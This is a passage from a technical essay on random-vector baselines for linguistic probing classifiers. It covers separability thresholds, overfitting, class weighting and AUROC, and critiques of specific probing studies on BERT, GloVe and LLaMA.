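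The change around that point is abrupt in large samples. With 3,561 examples and labels set by a fair coin, the probability that the training set is separable rises from about 2% at 1,720 dimensions to about 98% at 1,840. A probe with 2,000 dimensions could almost certainly reach 100% training accuracy, but its expected test accuracy would be 50%. Cover warned against assuming that a large number of randomly labeled training patterns will determine how a classifier labels a new one.

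Unequal classes are easier to separate. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extend Cover's result to logistic regression with an intercept and normal inputs. When the labels do not depend on the inputs, the threshold for $d/n$ is

$$\min_t \; \Big\{ p\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t-Z)_+^2\big] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(-t-Z)_+^2\big] \Big\},$$

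where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The threshold is 0.5 for equal classes and 0.255 for a 90% majority. In simulations with 4,000 examples and a 90% majority, the data were never separable when $d/n$ was below 0.24 and always separable when it was above 0.28. For a 70% majority the formula gives 0.447, which with 3,561 examples means about 1,590 dimensions.

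Beyond the threshold, logistic regression has no finite best fit, because scaling up a separating set of weights always reduces the training loss. The weights grow until a penalty or the iteration limit stops them. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) notes that the data are always separable if there are fewer examples than dimensions.

Probing experiments can fall on either side of these thresholds. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that common probing datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000, and remarked that most probes reach almost perfect training accuracy. Their own smallest two-class training sets had 256 examples, few enough that a linear probe on a 768-dimensional representation could fit any labelling.

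*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) explains how separability affects the scores. On test data, the scores within each class follow a normal curve. On training data they follow the same curve, except that every score short of a certain margin moves up to that margin. The effect is larger for the rare class. In a simulation with some real signal, 10,000 examples, 4,000 dimensions and a 15% minority, more than half of the minority class's training scores had moved up to the margin.

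One of Lyu and colleagues' real datasets consisted of 6,377 film reviews, 2% of them negative, with 768 features per review from the language model BERT. For a 2% minority, Candès and Sur's formula gives a threshold of about 0.087 dimensions per example, or 555 dimensions for 6,377 reviews. Random vectors with 768 dimensions would also be separable, so 100% training accuracy on these reviews would not be evidence that BERT's features encode sentiment.

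Multi-layer probes can memorise even more. Hastie and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which Zhang and others replaced the real training labels with random ones, and standard deep networks still fitted the data perfectly.

### Regularisation and early stopping

Ridge regularisation adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error. It shrinks the accidental weights, and if the intercept is exempt from the penalty, the probe moves back towards predicting the majority class. For independent coordinates of variance 1, the large-sample factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ becomes

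$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1+\gamma+\lambda}{\sqrt{(1-\gamma+\lambda)^2+4\gamma\lambda}}-1\right).$$

In the same example, $\lambda = 1$ raises expected accuracy from 61.9% to 68.9% at 768 dimensions, and from 53.0% to 64.7% at 3,000. The best penalty for random vectors is infinitely large, since the best weights are zero. A penalty chosen for the real representations may be far too weak for random vectors, so the two probes can overfit by different amounts even with identical settings.

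Hastie and colleagues note that stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to ridge regularisation. This comparison needs care for a random-vector probe, because early stopping normally limits the growth of the intercept as well as the weights. After a single gradient step from zero, using all 3,561 examples and 768 dimensions, the intercept is proportional to the average label, 0.4, while the noise from the weights has a standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt{768/3561}$, or 0.46. Accuracy is then about 62%, almost the same as for the fully trained probe.

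The scale of the vectors can substantially change the expected accuracy. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the noise after one step is a quarter as large, and the expected accuracy is 70.0%. Scale makes no difference to unregularised least squares run to completion, but with early stopping or a fixed penalty, two sets of random vectors that differ only in scale can give quite different baselines.

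### Class weighting and a missing intercept

Class weighting prevents a probe from gaining accuracy from unequal class frequencies. If the training loss gives both classes the same total weight, the weighted average label is 0, and the best intercept is also 0. Each prediction then depends on the noise in the weights, and the probe predicts each class about half the time. Its expected accuracy on the 70-to-30 task is 50%, however many examples it is trained on. Discarding examples until the classes are equal has the same effect. A random-vector probe trained in either way no longer measures how much a probe can gain from class frequencies.

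Weighting errors has less effect once a probe can separate the training data, because no training errors remain. Lyu and colleagues instead adjust the margins by class size, which they find crucial for accuracy on the minority class.

A probe without an intercept cannot learn the class shares from random vectors centred on zero. A vector and its negative are equally likely and get opposite scores, so the probe again predicts each class half the time. If the coordinates have a nonzero mean, the weights can replace the intercept. Suppose each of 768 coordinates is uniform between 0 and 1. Their sum has a mean of 384 and a standard deviation of 8, about 2% of the mean. The probe can therefore add a nearly constant amount to every score by giving every coordinate the same small weight.

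If a probe has no intercept, its baseline accuracy can be near 70% with random vectors drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, but near 50% with normal vectors centred on zero.

### Scores below chance

Overfitting alone can't push the expected accuracy below the rarest class's share, which is 50% with two equally common classes. A score well below that share suggests bad luck with a small test set or some dependence between the training and test data.

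Discussion of this began after Marks (2024) published *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* on the AI Alignment Forum. The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. Marks trained linear probes to predict XORs from the internal vectors of the language model LLaMA-2-13B, then repeated the experiment on a "reset" copy whose weights he had shuffled. Some probes had validation accuracies below 50%.

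One commenter objected that a probe trained with a reasonable loss on a large, independent sample of pure noise should learn to predict the more common class, and so score above 50%. Marks replied that fitting the truth of the statements was probably like fitting random data, and that the probe may have learned something about particular words. The probe was trained on 80% of about 3,000 statements, and the vectors had 5,120 dimensions. With more dimensions than training examples, a linear probe could have fitted any labelling perfectly. The commenter's expectation therefore doesn't apply to a probe of this size unless regularisation is strong.

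But overfitting doesn't explain accuracies below 50% either. For those, Marks pointed to the split between training and test data. Suppose the dataset contains ten statements about India, five true and five false. If the training set gets more of the true ones, the test set must get more of the false ones. A probe that learns to label statements about India as true will then be wrong more often than right. With eight statements for training and two for testing, a probe that predicts the more common training label, and guesses when there is a tie, has an expected accuracy of 28%.

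The commenter accepted this explanation, which is convincing because the standard error of accuracy on a test set of 600 is only about two points, so chance would rarely produce a score far below 50%. Marks later ran similar probes on 10,000 generated inputs, mainly to check that a larger dataset did not produce such low scores. Another commenter remained suspicious of validation accuracies far below 50% and ran a separate test on artificial vectors.

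The first commenter also suggested drawing the training and test sets independently, with replacement, taking perhaps 500 training and 100 test statements from each of the two lists of 1,500. This removes the negative dependence, but about 28% of the test statements would also be in the training set. A probe that memorised its training set would get all of those right, so it could score about 64% on random labels. Keeping all the statements about a country on the same side of the split would avoid the India problem without this overlap.

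Dependence can arise even when every vector is independent random noise. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) trained classifiers on random features and random labels. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example with a separate model trained on all the others and then pools the predictions. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty averaged an AUROC of 0.23, far below the no-signal score of 0.5. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers both averaged 0.48.

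Leave-one-out cross-validation can push a probe trained on random vectors below chance because holding out an example slightly shifts the class balance. Holding out a positive example leaves slightly fewer positives in the training set, so the model gives that example a slightly lower score. Holding out a negative example has the opposite effect. A model that has learned little except the average label therefore ranks positives below negatives. The effect is most extreme for the majority-class baseline. With 50 examples of each class, holding one out always makes the other class the majority, so the baseline predicts the wrong class and its accuracy is 0%.

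Stratifying the split solves this if every fold can have exactly the same class shares. Austin and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.50 when they left out five examples at a time and the class shares were multiples of 20%. With shares such as 10% or 30%, which five examples cannot match, the scores stayed below 0.45. They also developed a correction for leave-one-out: for each held-out example, they remove one training example of the opposite class. This keeps the training shares constant, and the scores returned to about 0.5.

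### Fresh and fixed random vectors

The calculations above assume that each example gets its own random vector. In word-level tasks, researchers can instead draw one random vector for each word type and reuse it whenever the word occurs. The vectors come from the same distribution either way, but a reused vector identifies the word.

If each word type has a fixed random vector, a probe can learn which label usually goes with each word. When there are no more word types than dimensions, the vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear probe can assign any combination of scores to the words. Suppose that 90% of test words also occur in training, that each word has its usual label 95% of the time, and that 70% of all words belong to the most common class. A probe on fixed vectors could reach about 92.5% accuracy by predicting the usual label for words seen in training and the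 most common class for the rest. If each occurrence of a word gets a new random vector instead, the probe's expected accuracy is at most 70%.

The 22-point difference comes from word identity, which helps predict the labels. A fixed-vector probe is therefore a baseline for the accuracy possible from word identity and class frequencies alone. A control task instead keeps the real representations and gives each word a random label. An untrained network's embedding layer also assigns each word type a fixed random vector.

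In sentence tasks, too, a fresh random vector for each sentence has no information about that sentence, but an average of fixed random word vectors contains some information about which words the sentence uses.

Even with fresh vectors, what the probe learns depends on when the program draws them. If the program draws one vector per example and keeps it throughout training, the probe can memorise it. If the program instead draws a new vector every time the probe sees an example, the probe can't memorise the vectors and, with enough passes through the data, moves towards predicting the majority class. Only the first procedure reproduces the overfitting that a probe on real representations would show with the same number of examples and dimensions.

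## Experiments by Klubička and Kelleher with both random baselines

In a 2022 study of where sentence vectors store information, Klubička and Kelleher used both random predictions and probes trained on random vectors as baselines. Most probing work looks at the values in a vector's individual dimensions, but they suspected that its norm, or length, might carry linguistic information too. To test this, they replaced parts of each vector with noise and retrained the probe, so they needed to know how a probe scores when no information is left.

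Klubička and Kelleher also compared the two baselines to see how much a probe gains from class imbalance. They reasoned that random predictions ignore the class shares, while a probe trained on random vectors can learn only the class shares, so the difference between the two scores should show this gain. The difference was practically zero on every task, but their metric would have made it zero anyway.

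### Ten sentence tasks and two kinds of vectors

The data came from the ten tasks that Conneau and colleagues built, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. Six tasks have two classes. In three, the probe predicts the tense of the main verb, whether its subject is singular or plural, or whether its object is singular or plural. In the other three, it detects whether two adjacent words have swapped places (bigram shift), whether a different word has replaced a noun or verb (odd man out), or whether two joined clauses are in reverse order. In the remaining four tasks, the probe predicts the sentence's length (six bands), the depth of its parse tree (eight classes), its top-level grammatical structure (20 classes), or which of 1,000 words it contains.

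Klubička and Kelleher probed vectors from GloVe and BERT. GloVe gives each word a fixed vector based on which words tend to occur near it, while BERT's vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence. They averaged the word vectors in each sentence to get one vector per sentence, with 300 dimensions for GloVe and 768 for BERT. The probe was a multi-layer perceptron with one hidden layer of 100 units. They used scikit-learn's default settings, so training ran for up to 200 passes through the data without early stopping.

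Klubička and Kelleher trained each probe 50 times and reported the average AUROC with a 99% confidence interval. The interval covers randomness in training and in the noise, but not in the choice of test sentences. They considered two averages different only if their intervals did not overlap. They did not specify whether the random predictions were drawn uniformly or in proportion to the class frequencies, though only a uniform draw would remove the class frequencies as they describe.

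The study has 40 baseline averages, one for each combination of ten tasks, two kinds of vectors and two baselines. All of them lie between 0.4981 and 0.5014, and every interval includes 0.5. Ranking 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative sentences at random gives an AUROC with a standard deviation of 0.0058, so the average of 50 independent runs should have an interval of about ±0.002. The reported intervals on the two-class tasks are close to this, ranging from ±0.0018 to ±0.0026.

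On bigram shift, GloVe scored 0.5017, no better than either baseline, while BERT scored 0.9382. The GloVe result is expected, since swapping two words does not change the average of their vectors.

GloVe's score of 0.5493 on the reversed-clause task is harder to explain. An average ignores the order of words and clauses, yet this score is far above the baselines, with an interval of only ±0.0019. The probe must be using differences in which words or word forms the two groups of sentences contain. Conneau and colleagues had described a similar result, 54.8% accuracy for averages of another set of word vectors, as random performance. With 10,000 test sentences, the standard error is half a percentage point, so that result was almost certainly above chance too. Comparison with a random baseline can show that a probe found some information in the vectors, but that information may not be the property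 the task is meant to test.

### Random baselines as a floor for ablations

Klubička and Kelleher used ablations, which remove one component of a system to see what depends on it. They removed the information in a vector's direction by replacing every value with a random one and rescaling the result to the original norm. To remove the information in the norm, they kept the direction and rescaled the vector to a random norm. They kept the number of dimensions the same in both cases because a probe with fewer dimensions would be less likely to find an accidental split in the data.

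Klubička and Kelleher chose random norms over the simpler option of giving all vectors the same norm because vectors with equal norms by one measure can still differ by another. When they rescaled the GloVe vectors so that the absolute values in each summed to the same total, the Euclidean norms still had a correlation of 0.72 with sentence length.

Applying both ablations leaves a random vector, so the score should fall to the level of the random-vector probe. That gives a simple test. If a probe scores above the baselines when only the norm is intact, and falls to the baselines once the norm is random too, then the norm carried information about the task. These are some of the scores, for which the floor is 0.50 throughout:

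| Task | GloVe | GloVe, norm only | BERT | BERT, norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 0.9475 | 0.5481 | 0.9733 | 0.5047 |
| Word content | 0.9974 | 0.5040 | 0.9820 | 0.5013 |
| Tree depth | 0.7799 | 0.5137 | 0.7751 | 0.5004 |
| Top-level structure | 0.9512 | 0.5331 | 0.9562 | 0.5093 |
| Tense | 0.8632 | 0.5013 | 0.9135 | 0.5007 |
| Bigram shift | 0.5017 | 0.4990 | 0.9382 | 0.5560 |
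| Odd man out | 0.5291 | 0.5005 | 0.6401 | 0.5272 |

On bigram shift, the probe scored 0.9382 with BERT's original vectors and 0.556 (±0.0025) when their direction was randomised but their norm was kept. The score fell to 0.4972 when the norm was randomised as well, and the probe trained on random vectors scored 0.5005. These differences are too large to be noise, so BERT's norm carries some information about word order. Most of that information seems to be available from the direction too, because randomising the norm alone only lowered the score to 0.9371.

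The floor is a more useful comparison here than the score on the intact vectors. Randomising GloVe's norms alone lowered the score by up to 0.011 on nine of the ten tasks, including some, such as tense, where the norm-only score was at the floor. Klubička and Kelleher attributed these small drops to a side effect of the noise and relied on the norm-only scores instead.

They concluded that BERT's norm carries information relevant to the bigram shift, odd man out and top-level structure tasks. By their own rule, they should have included sentence length, since its norm-only interval of 0.5039 to 0.5055 is entirely above both baselines' intervals. The effect is tiny, but it's larger than GloVe's on word content (0.504), which they did count.

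A score at or near the floor is weaker evidence that information is missing. BERT's norm has a correlation of −0.32 with the bigram shift labels, so sentences with swapped words tend to have shorter vectors. If the norms are roughly normally distributed within each class, ranking the sentences by norm alone would give an AUROC of about 0.69. The probe reached only 0.556 because it had to learn to compute the norm from 768 noisy values, which it could also memorise during training.

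### Hypernyms, with classes balanced by construction

Klubička and Kelleher (2023), in *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, applied the same method to pairs of words in which one is a hypernym, or more general term, of the other. For example, "direction" is a hypernym of "north". They took the pairs from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and joined the two words' vectors end to end. The probe had to predict whether the first word was the hypernym.

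They included every pair in both orders, so exactly half of the 493,494 examples belong to each class. They set aside the test pairs before duplicating, which kept both orders of a pair on the same side of the split.

Klubička and Kelleher tested GloVe and word2vec, two methods of producing fixed word vectors. For each method, they used one set of vectors trained on ordinary text and one trained on artificial text, which they generated by random walks through WordNet. Both baselines scored between 0.4997 and 0.5001 on all four sets, and the intact vectors scored between 0.88 and 0.93.

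The clearest evidence in their studies that the norm carries information came from GloVe vectors trained on WordNet. Probes scored 0.6621 on these vectors when only the norm was intact and 0.5006 when both components were random. For GloVe vectors trained on ordinary text, the norm-only score was 0.5002.

Although the classes were balanced and the baselines scored as expected, they did not reveal one large shortcut. WordNet's hierarchy has far more specific words than general ones, and each word tends to appear mostly in one role. Klubička and Kelleher suspected that a probe might exploit this, so they trained probes on only one word of each pair. These probes still scored between 0.84 and 0.85. A random-vector probe cannot detect this shortcut because new random vectors remove the words' identities along with all other information about them.

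Klubička and Kelleher also gave the probe half of each word's vector, which kept the number of dimensions the same as for one whole word. With word2vec, this raised the scores to between 0.89 and 0.90, which they took as a sign that the probe was inferring a relationship between the words. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because a probe given both words can score higher by using what it has learned about each word's usual role, without relating the words to each other.

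### Idioms, with unequal classes

Of the three studies, only the third has a two-class task with clearly unequal classes. In *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things*, Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2023) probed for whether a sentence uses an expression such as "blow the whistle" idiomatically or literally. Their dataset has 749 idiomatic and 456 literal sentences, so always answering "idiomatic" would be right for 62% of them.

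The sentences contain 28 expressions. The researchers trained on 21 of them and tested on the other seven, so that the probe could not succeed by memorising particular phrases. In one version they fixed the split so that no verb appeared in both sets, and in another they drew seven test expressions at random for each run. On the fixed split GloVe scored 0.7485 and BERT 0.8411, and both did slightly better on the random splits. The baselines again stayed close to 0.50, ranging from 0.4994 to 0.5013.

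The intervals around these baselines, ±0.0013 to ±0.0015, are surprisingly narrow. Even if the test set contained all 1,205 sentences, 50 random rankings would give a 99% interval of about ±0.006. Reaching the reported precision would take many hundreds of runs. Klubička and colleagues report 50 runs, but they also mention increasing the number to compensate for the small dataset, which may explain the narrow intervals.

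When only the norm was left intact, neither GloVe nor BERT scored above the random baselines. This puzzled Klubička and Kelleher because the norms correlate with the labels, at about −0.18 for both encoders. They called the evidence conflicting, suspected that the dataset was too small and too unbalanced, and left the question open.

The probe may have missed the signal in the norm. By the same calculation as for bigram shift, a correlation of that size means that ranking the sentences by norm alone would give an AUROC of about 0.60. A probe could easily miss a signal that weak when it has to learn to compute the norm from hundreds of random values, with at most about 1,200 training sentences. But the correlation might also reflect differences between particular expressions, which would not help the probe on new expressions. Giving the probe the norm as its only input would be a simple way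 to test these explanations.

### Class shares under AUROC

All three papers give the same reason for using two baselines, but none of these experiments could have shown that a probe had learned the class proportions. With two classes, AUROC is always 0.5 when the vectors carry no signal, so a probe that learned the proportions perfectly from random vectors would score the same as random guessing.

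A probe also had little to learn about class shares in the original ten tasks. The majority-class accuracy that Conneau and colleagues report is 50.0% on all six two-class tasks and 5.0% on the 20-class structure task. The other three tasks have unequal classes, and always predicting the most common class would beat a uniform guess by 3.3 percentage points for sentence length, 5.4 for tree depth and 0.4 for word content. The hypernym classes are exactly equal. The idiom study is the only one in which accuracy could have clearly separated the two baselines. Uniform predictions would score 50% there, and a random-vector probe could score up to 62% if the test set had the same class shares as the full dataset.

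For tasks with more than two classes, the result also depends on how the AUROCs for the different classes are combined. The 2022 paper doesn't specify an averaging method, but it links to scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score* function. In a version from around that time, the function supported only macro and weighted averages for multiclass labels, and both have a no-signal score of 0.5. More recent versions also offer micro-averaging, where knowing the class shares can raise the score.

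Klubička and colleagues say they used micro-averaged AUROC for the idioms, and call it the most appropriate metric for unbalanced labels. But for two-class labels, the function ignores the averaging setting and returns the ordinary AUROC. The baselines of 0.50 on both GloVe-sized and BERT-sized vectors are consistent with this. If the researchers had coded each class as a separate column and pooled the scores, a probe that had learned only the class proportions would have scored about 0.62. An overfitted probe would have scored less, but probably not 0.50 on both vector sizes.

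Klubička and Kelleher nonetheless make a good case for AUROC. In the hypernym paper, they explain that they wanted a metric that reflects a real signal in the vectors even when the probe could learn the label distribution instead, and AUROC does that. Its chance-level score is also the same for every task, whether the task has two classes or 1,000, which makes the norm-only scores much easier to compare across tasks than accuracy would. Because AUROC already accounts for class imbalance, their conclusions about GloVe and BERT don't depend on the baselines to measure it.

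The random-vector probe still served as a test of the code in these studies. If the researchers had scored the probe on its training sentences, or left the label among the inputs, it would have scored well above 0.5. It would not detect duplicate sentences in the training and test sets, however, because each copy would get its own random vector. The version with both components ablated also confirms that the noise removes what it should.

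## Random-vector probes scored by accuracy and F1

Unlike two-class AUROC, accuracy and F1 have no fixed score for a probe whose inputs carry no signal. A large gap between a real probe and a random-vector probe can therefore be partly due to how researchers trained the latter.

### Narrative categories in *Pride and Prejudice*

Bei and colleagues, whose class shares were the example above, asked whether BERT's vectors distinguish words that convey a story's time, space, causality and characters. They used ChatGPT to label 5,088 tokens from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice*, then checked every label by hand. A token is usually a word but can be a phrase such as "in front of". Tokens outside the four categories went into a fifth class, "others", which holds 70.1% of the data, while causality has only 25 tokens.

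The probe was a logistic regression on the 768-dimensional vectors from BERT's last layer. Bei and colleagues trained it on 3,561 tokens and tested it on 1,527, with the same class proportions in both sets. They weighted the classes so that each had the same total influence on the training loss. An error on a causality token therefore counted about 150 times as much as an error on a token from "others".

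For the control, the researchers drew a new vector for every token from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same standard deviation as BERT's values, 0.5355. They kept the labels, class weights and training settings the same. The probe trained on BERT's vectors had an accuracy of 94%, and the probe trained on random vectors had 47%. The researchers took this difference as confirmation that BERT encodes narrative information.

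But always predicting "others" would have been right for 1,071 of the 1,527 test tokens, or 70.1%. Bei and colleagues don't report this baseline. The real probe beats it by about 24 points, which is only half the 47-point gap.

Their conclusion holds under the harder comparison. The real probe's macro recall, or balanced accuracy, was 0.83, which is 79% of the way from the no-signal score of 0.20 to a perfect score. Its accuracy was 80% of the way from the majority-class baseline to 100%. The macro recall is fairly imprecise because the test set has only eight causality tokens, but sampling error cannot explain a score of 0.83. The probe found six of the eight, and missing one more would have lowered macro recall by 2.5 points.

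It is less certain what the probe learned. Each token got its own random vector, so the control could not use word identity, whereas the real probe could. Pronouns make up 60% of the character tokens, so a probe that only recognised "he" and "she" would get many of those tokens right. The 25 causality tokens include only seven different words, and 17 of the tokens are "for" or "therefore". Bei and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have learned particular words, although "for" also occurs in the "others" class, so recognising it is not always enough to identify a causality token. They plan to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only each token's part of speech.

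### Why the random-vector probe scored only 47%

Overfitting alone would explain about eight of the 23 points between the random-vector probe and the majority-class baseline. This rough estimate comes from the earlier least-squares example, which gave 62% for the same number of examples and dimensions but had only two classes and no class weights. Class weighting probably explains most of the other 15 points, since it removes the reward for favouring "others".

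If weighting had worked fully, the control would have predicted all five classes about equally often and scored 20%. It probably scored higher because class weights have little effect once a probe has no training errors left to correct. The control had 0.216 dimensions per training example. By Candès and Sur's formula, the threshold at which random vectors can perfectly separate a class with a 3.5% share, such as time, from everything else is about 0.13. The thresholds for space and causality are lower. The threshold for the character class is about 0.40, so training errors remained there and weighting could still shift predictions from "others" to "character".

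The reported scores are consistent with this. A classifier that ignored its input and predicted "others" 55% of the time, "character" 35% and the three rare classes together 10% would have an expected accuracy of 47% and a macro-F1 of about 0.19. The control's macro-F1 was 0.20. The control's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much a probe can gain from knowing the class shares. An unweighted control would have measured this better, though overfitting would still have lowered its accuracy below 70.1%.

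### Other comparisons by accuracy

The same problem appears in *Beyond Speedup* (2026), which tests whether the data a language model caches while generating text can serve as a representation. In an appendix, it compares classifiers trained on a Llama model's hidden states with classifiers trained on vectors of 256 normally distributed random numbers:

| Dataset | Classes | Random vectors | Hidden states |
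|---|---|---|---|
| FinancialPhrasebank | 3 | 0.327 | 0.625 |
| AmazonCounterfactual | 2 | 0.522 | 0.353 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 0.072 | 0.594 |
| TweetTopic | 6 | 0.159 | 0.371 |

All four random-vector accuracies are within about two points of $1/K$, as they would be if the classifiers had learned nothing about class shares. *FinBERT* (2019), which uses the same collection of financial sentences, reports that almost 60% of them are neutral. If the test set has a similar share, always answering "neutral" would score nearly 0.60. The probe trained on hidden states scores 0.625, which is 30 points above the random-vector probes but only about three points above always answering "neutral". The hidden states may well contain more information about sentiment than this small margin suggests, but balanced accuracy would be needed to find out.

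When classes are equal in size, a probe trained on random vectors has an expected accuracy at chance, even if it overfits. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes to predict whether the subject of a prompt such as "The keys to the cabinet" is singular or plural. They probed the language model Pythia-6.9B at 32 points during its training. By step 512, the real probe was close to perfect, while a control probe trained on Gaussian vectors of the same size stayed near chance. With 320 prompts and five folds, each probe had about 256 training examples and 4,096 dimensions, enough to fit any labelling. They use the control to test whether a classifier can fit unrelated inputs, and they balance the labels to prevent unequal class sizes from affecting accuracy.

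Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, use a baseline similar to the random-vector probe. They probe for concepts such as ambition and envy. For the baseline, they train the probe on vectors the language model produces from random tokens, then test it on vectors from real text. A boundary learned from random tokens might put nearly all the real vectors on one side. Their classes are balanced, so accuracy would still be about 50%, but on a test set split 90 to 10 it could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

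### Controlled scores for semantic relations

Bei and colleagues reported the two accuracies side by side. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) subtract the random-vector probe's score from the real probe's. They call the result controlled performance and use it throughout their main text.

Cao and colleagues' probe receives the vectors of two nouns and predicts how the nouns are related, choosing from seven classes. Hypernymy and hyponymy link general and specific terms, such as "bird" and "robin", while holonymy and meronymy link wholes and parts, such as "body" and "leg". The other classes are synonymy, antonymy and unrelated pairs. They took the nouns from SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators marked the sense of each word, and the relations from WordNet. This gave them 2.7 million pairs of word occurrences.

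For each relation $r$, the probe learns a matrix $W_r$ and computes the score

$$z_r = e_w^\top W_r e_v ,$$

where $e_w$ and $e_v$ are the two words' vectors. It predicts the relation with the highest score. For the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, the seven matrices contain 117 million weights.

Cao and colleagues divided the words' dictionary forms into four folds, so that no test word appeared in training in any form. They dropped pairs that were split between training and test. With a random division, only about one pair in 16 would have both words in a given test fold. Antonymy has 125 distinct pairs of dictionary forms, which leaves about eight per test fold. They did not stratify by relation, so they repeated the four-fold procedure ten times to reduce the effect of uneven folds.

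For the control, they gave each word occurrence a random vector with the same number of dimensions as the model's vectors and values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The paper does not print the control's scores, but subtracting the controlled F1 scores from the raw ones in its appendix recovers them to within 0.01. For LLaMA they are:

| Relation | Share of pairs | Real probe | Random-vector probe | Controlled F1 |
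|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 28.5% | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Hyponymy | 27.9% | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Holonymy | 6.9% | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Meronymy | 7.6% | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Synonymy | 7.2% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Antonymy | 3.5% | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | 18.5% | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

Cao and colleagues concluded from scores like these that the models' vectors represent asymmetric relations, such as hypernymy and holonymy, more clearly than symmetric ones, such as synonymy.

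### What subtraction assumes

Cao and colleagues reason that a probe's score reflects both the information in the representations and the probe's ability to fit the label distribution. A random-vector probe has access only to the label distribution, so subtracting its score should remove the contribution from label fitting. They cite Belinkov's survey for this control, although the survey's random baselines are randomised networks rather than random vectors.

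The control seems to have learned the class shares. Guessing classes at random in proportion to their shares would give F1 scores equal to the shares in the table, and the control's F1 scores are all slightly lower. The probe has no intercept, but the nonzero mean of the uniform vectors can serve as one.

This doesn't mean the real probe's score is a sum of two parts. If a probe labelled every pair correctly, none of its score would come from class shares, yet its controlled F1 would be 0.76 for hypernymy and 1.00 for antonymy. Subtracting the control's full score makes less sense as the real probe gets better.

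The amount subtracted also varies between models. On hypernymy, the control scored 0.24 for LLaMA and 0.19 for ModernBERT, whose vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so subtraction shrank LLaMA's lead from 0.07 to 0.02. The label distribution was the same for both controls, so the difference between their scores must come from how they trained on vectors of different sizes, or from chance.

Subtraction works best if the real probe and its control overfit to the same extent. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, made this condition precise for cross-entropy loss. If the control's vectors are pure noise, their result becomes

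$$L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{real}} = I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}} .$$

Here $L$ is a probe's expected loss on new data, and $I(T;R)$ is the mutual information between labels and representations, which measures how much the representations reduce uncertainty about the label. Each KL term is the extra loss that results when a probe's probabilities differ from the true ones. If the control overfits more than the real probe, the difference between their losses overstates the information in the representations.

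The control's KL term can be estimated when its inputs are noise vectors, although Zhu and Rudzicz say that neither KL term can be computed. For noise vectors, the true probabilities are the class shares, so the control's KL term equals its loss minus the entropy of the labels. A large test set is enough to estimate this term. Researchers can also leave out the control and subtract the real probe's loss from the label entropy. This gives $I(T;R) - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}}$, which never exceeds the true information.

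Neither study gives much reason to expect the real and random probes to overfit equally. In Cao and colleagues' data, the 769,979 hypernymy pairs come from only 3,571 distinct pairs of word senses. Occurrences of the same word tend to have similar real vectors but unrelated random ones, so the control has far more independent inputs to learn from. Bei and colleagues matched the variance of BERT's values but not the correlations between them. The first two principal components, the directions of greatest variation, account for 13.7% of the variance among their narrative tokens, but would account for less than 1% in independent noise of the same size. Correlations don't matter for unregularised least squares, but they can matter with a penalty or early stopping.

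With F1, how much the control overfits can change which relation a model appears to encode better. If Cao and colleagues' control had learned the class shares perfectly and always predicted hypernymy, the most common relation, the class shares in the table imply that its F1 would have been 0.44 for hypernymy and 0 for every other relation. LLaMA's controlled F1 would then have been 0.05 for hypernymy and 0.15 for synonymy, instead of the published 0.25 and 0.10.

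Even with an ideal control, differences in F1 are hard to compare between common and rare classes. Suppose a probe finds 60% of a class's members and wrongly includes 10% of everything else. If the class makes up 28% of the data, the probe's F1 is 0.39 higher than that of a no-signal probe that predicts the class equally often. If the class makes up 3.5%, the difference is only 0.22, though the probe separates members from non-members equally well.

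Comparing relations of similar size avoids most of this problem. Holonymy, meronymy and synonymy each make up about 7% of the pairs, and the control scored 0.05 on all three. LLaMA's controlled F1 is 0.27 for holonymy, 0.21 for meronymy and 0.10 for synonymy. This difference is better evidence for Cao and colleagues' conclusion than the contrast between hypernymy and synonymy.

### What a negative difference can mean

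Some of Cao and colleagues' controlled scores are negative, mostly in a test of transitivity. Hypernymy is transitive, so if "bird" is a hypernym of "robin" and "animal" is a hypernym of "bird", then "animal" is also a hypernym of "robin". Cao and colleagues trained the probe only on direct pairs and tested it on indirect ones, two to nine links apart, with equal numbers of hypernymy and hyponymy pairs. LLaMA's controlled scores were 0.15 for hypernymy and 0.12 for hyponymy. The diffusion language model LLaDA scored −0.02 and −0.06, and fastText's static word vectors scored −0.06 and −0.16.

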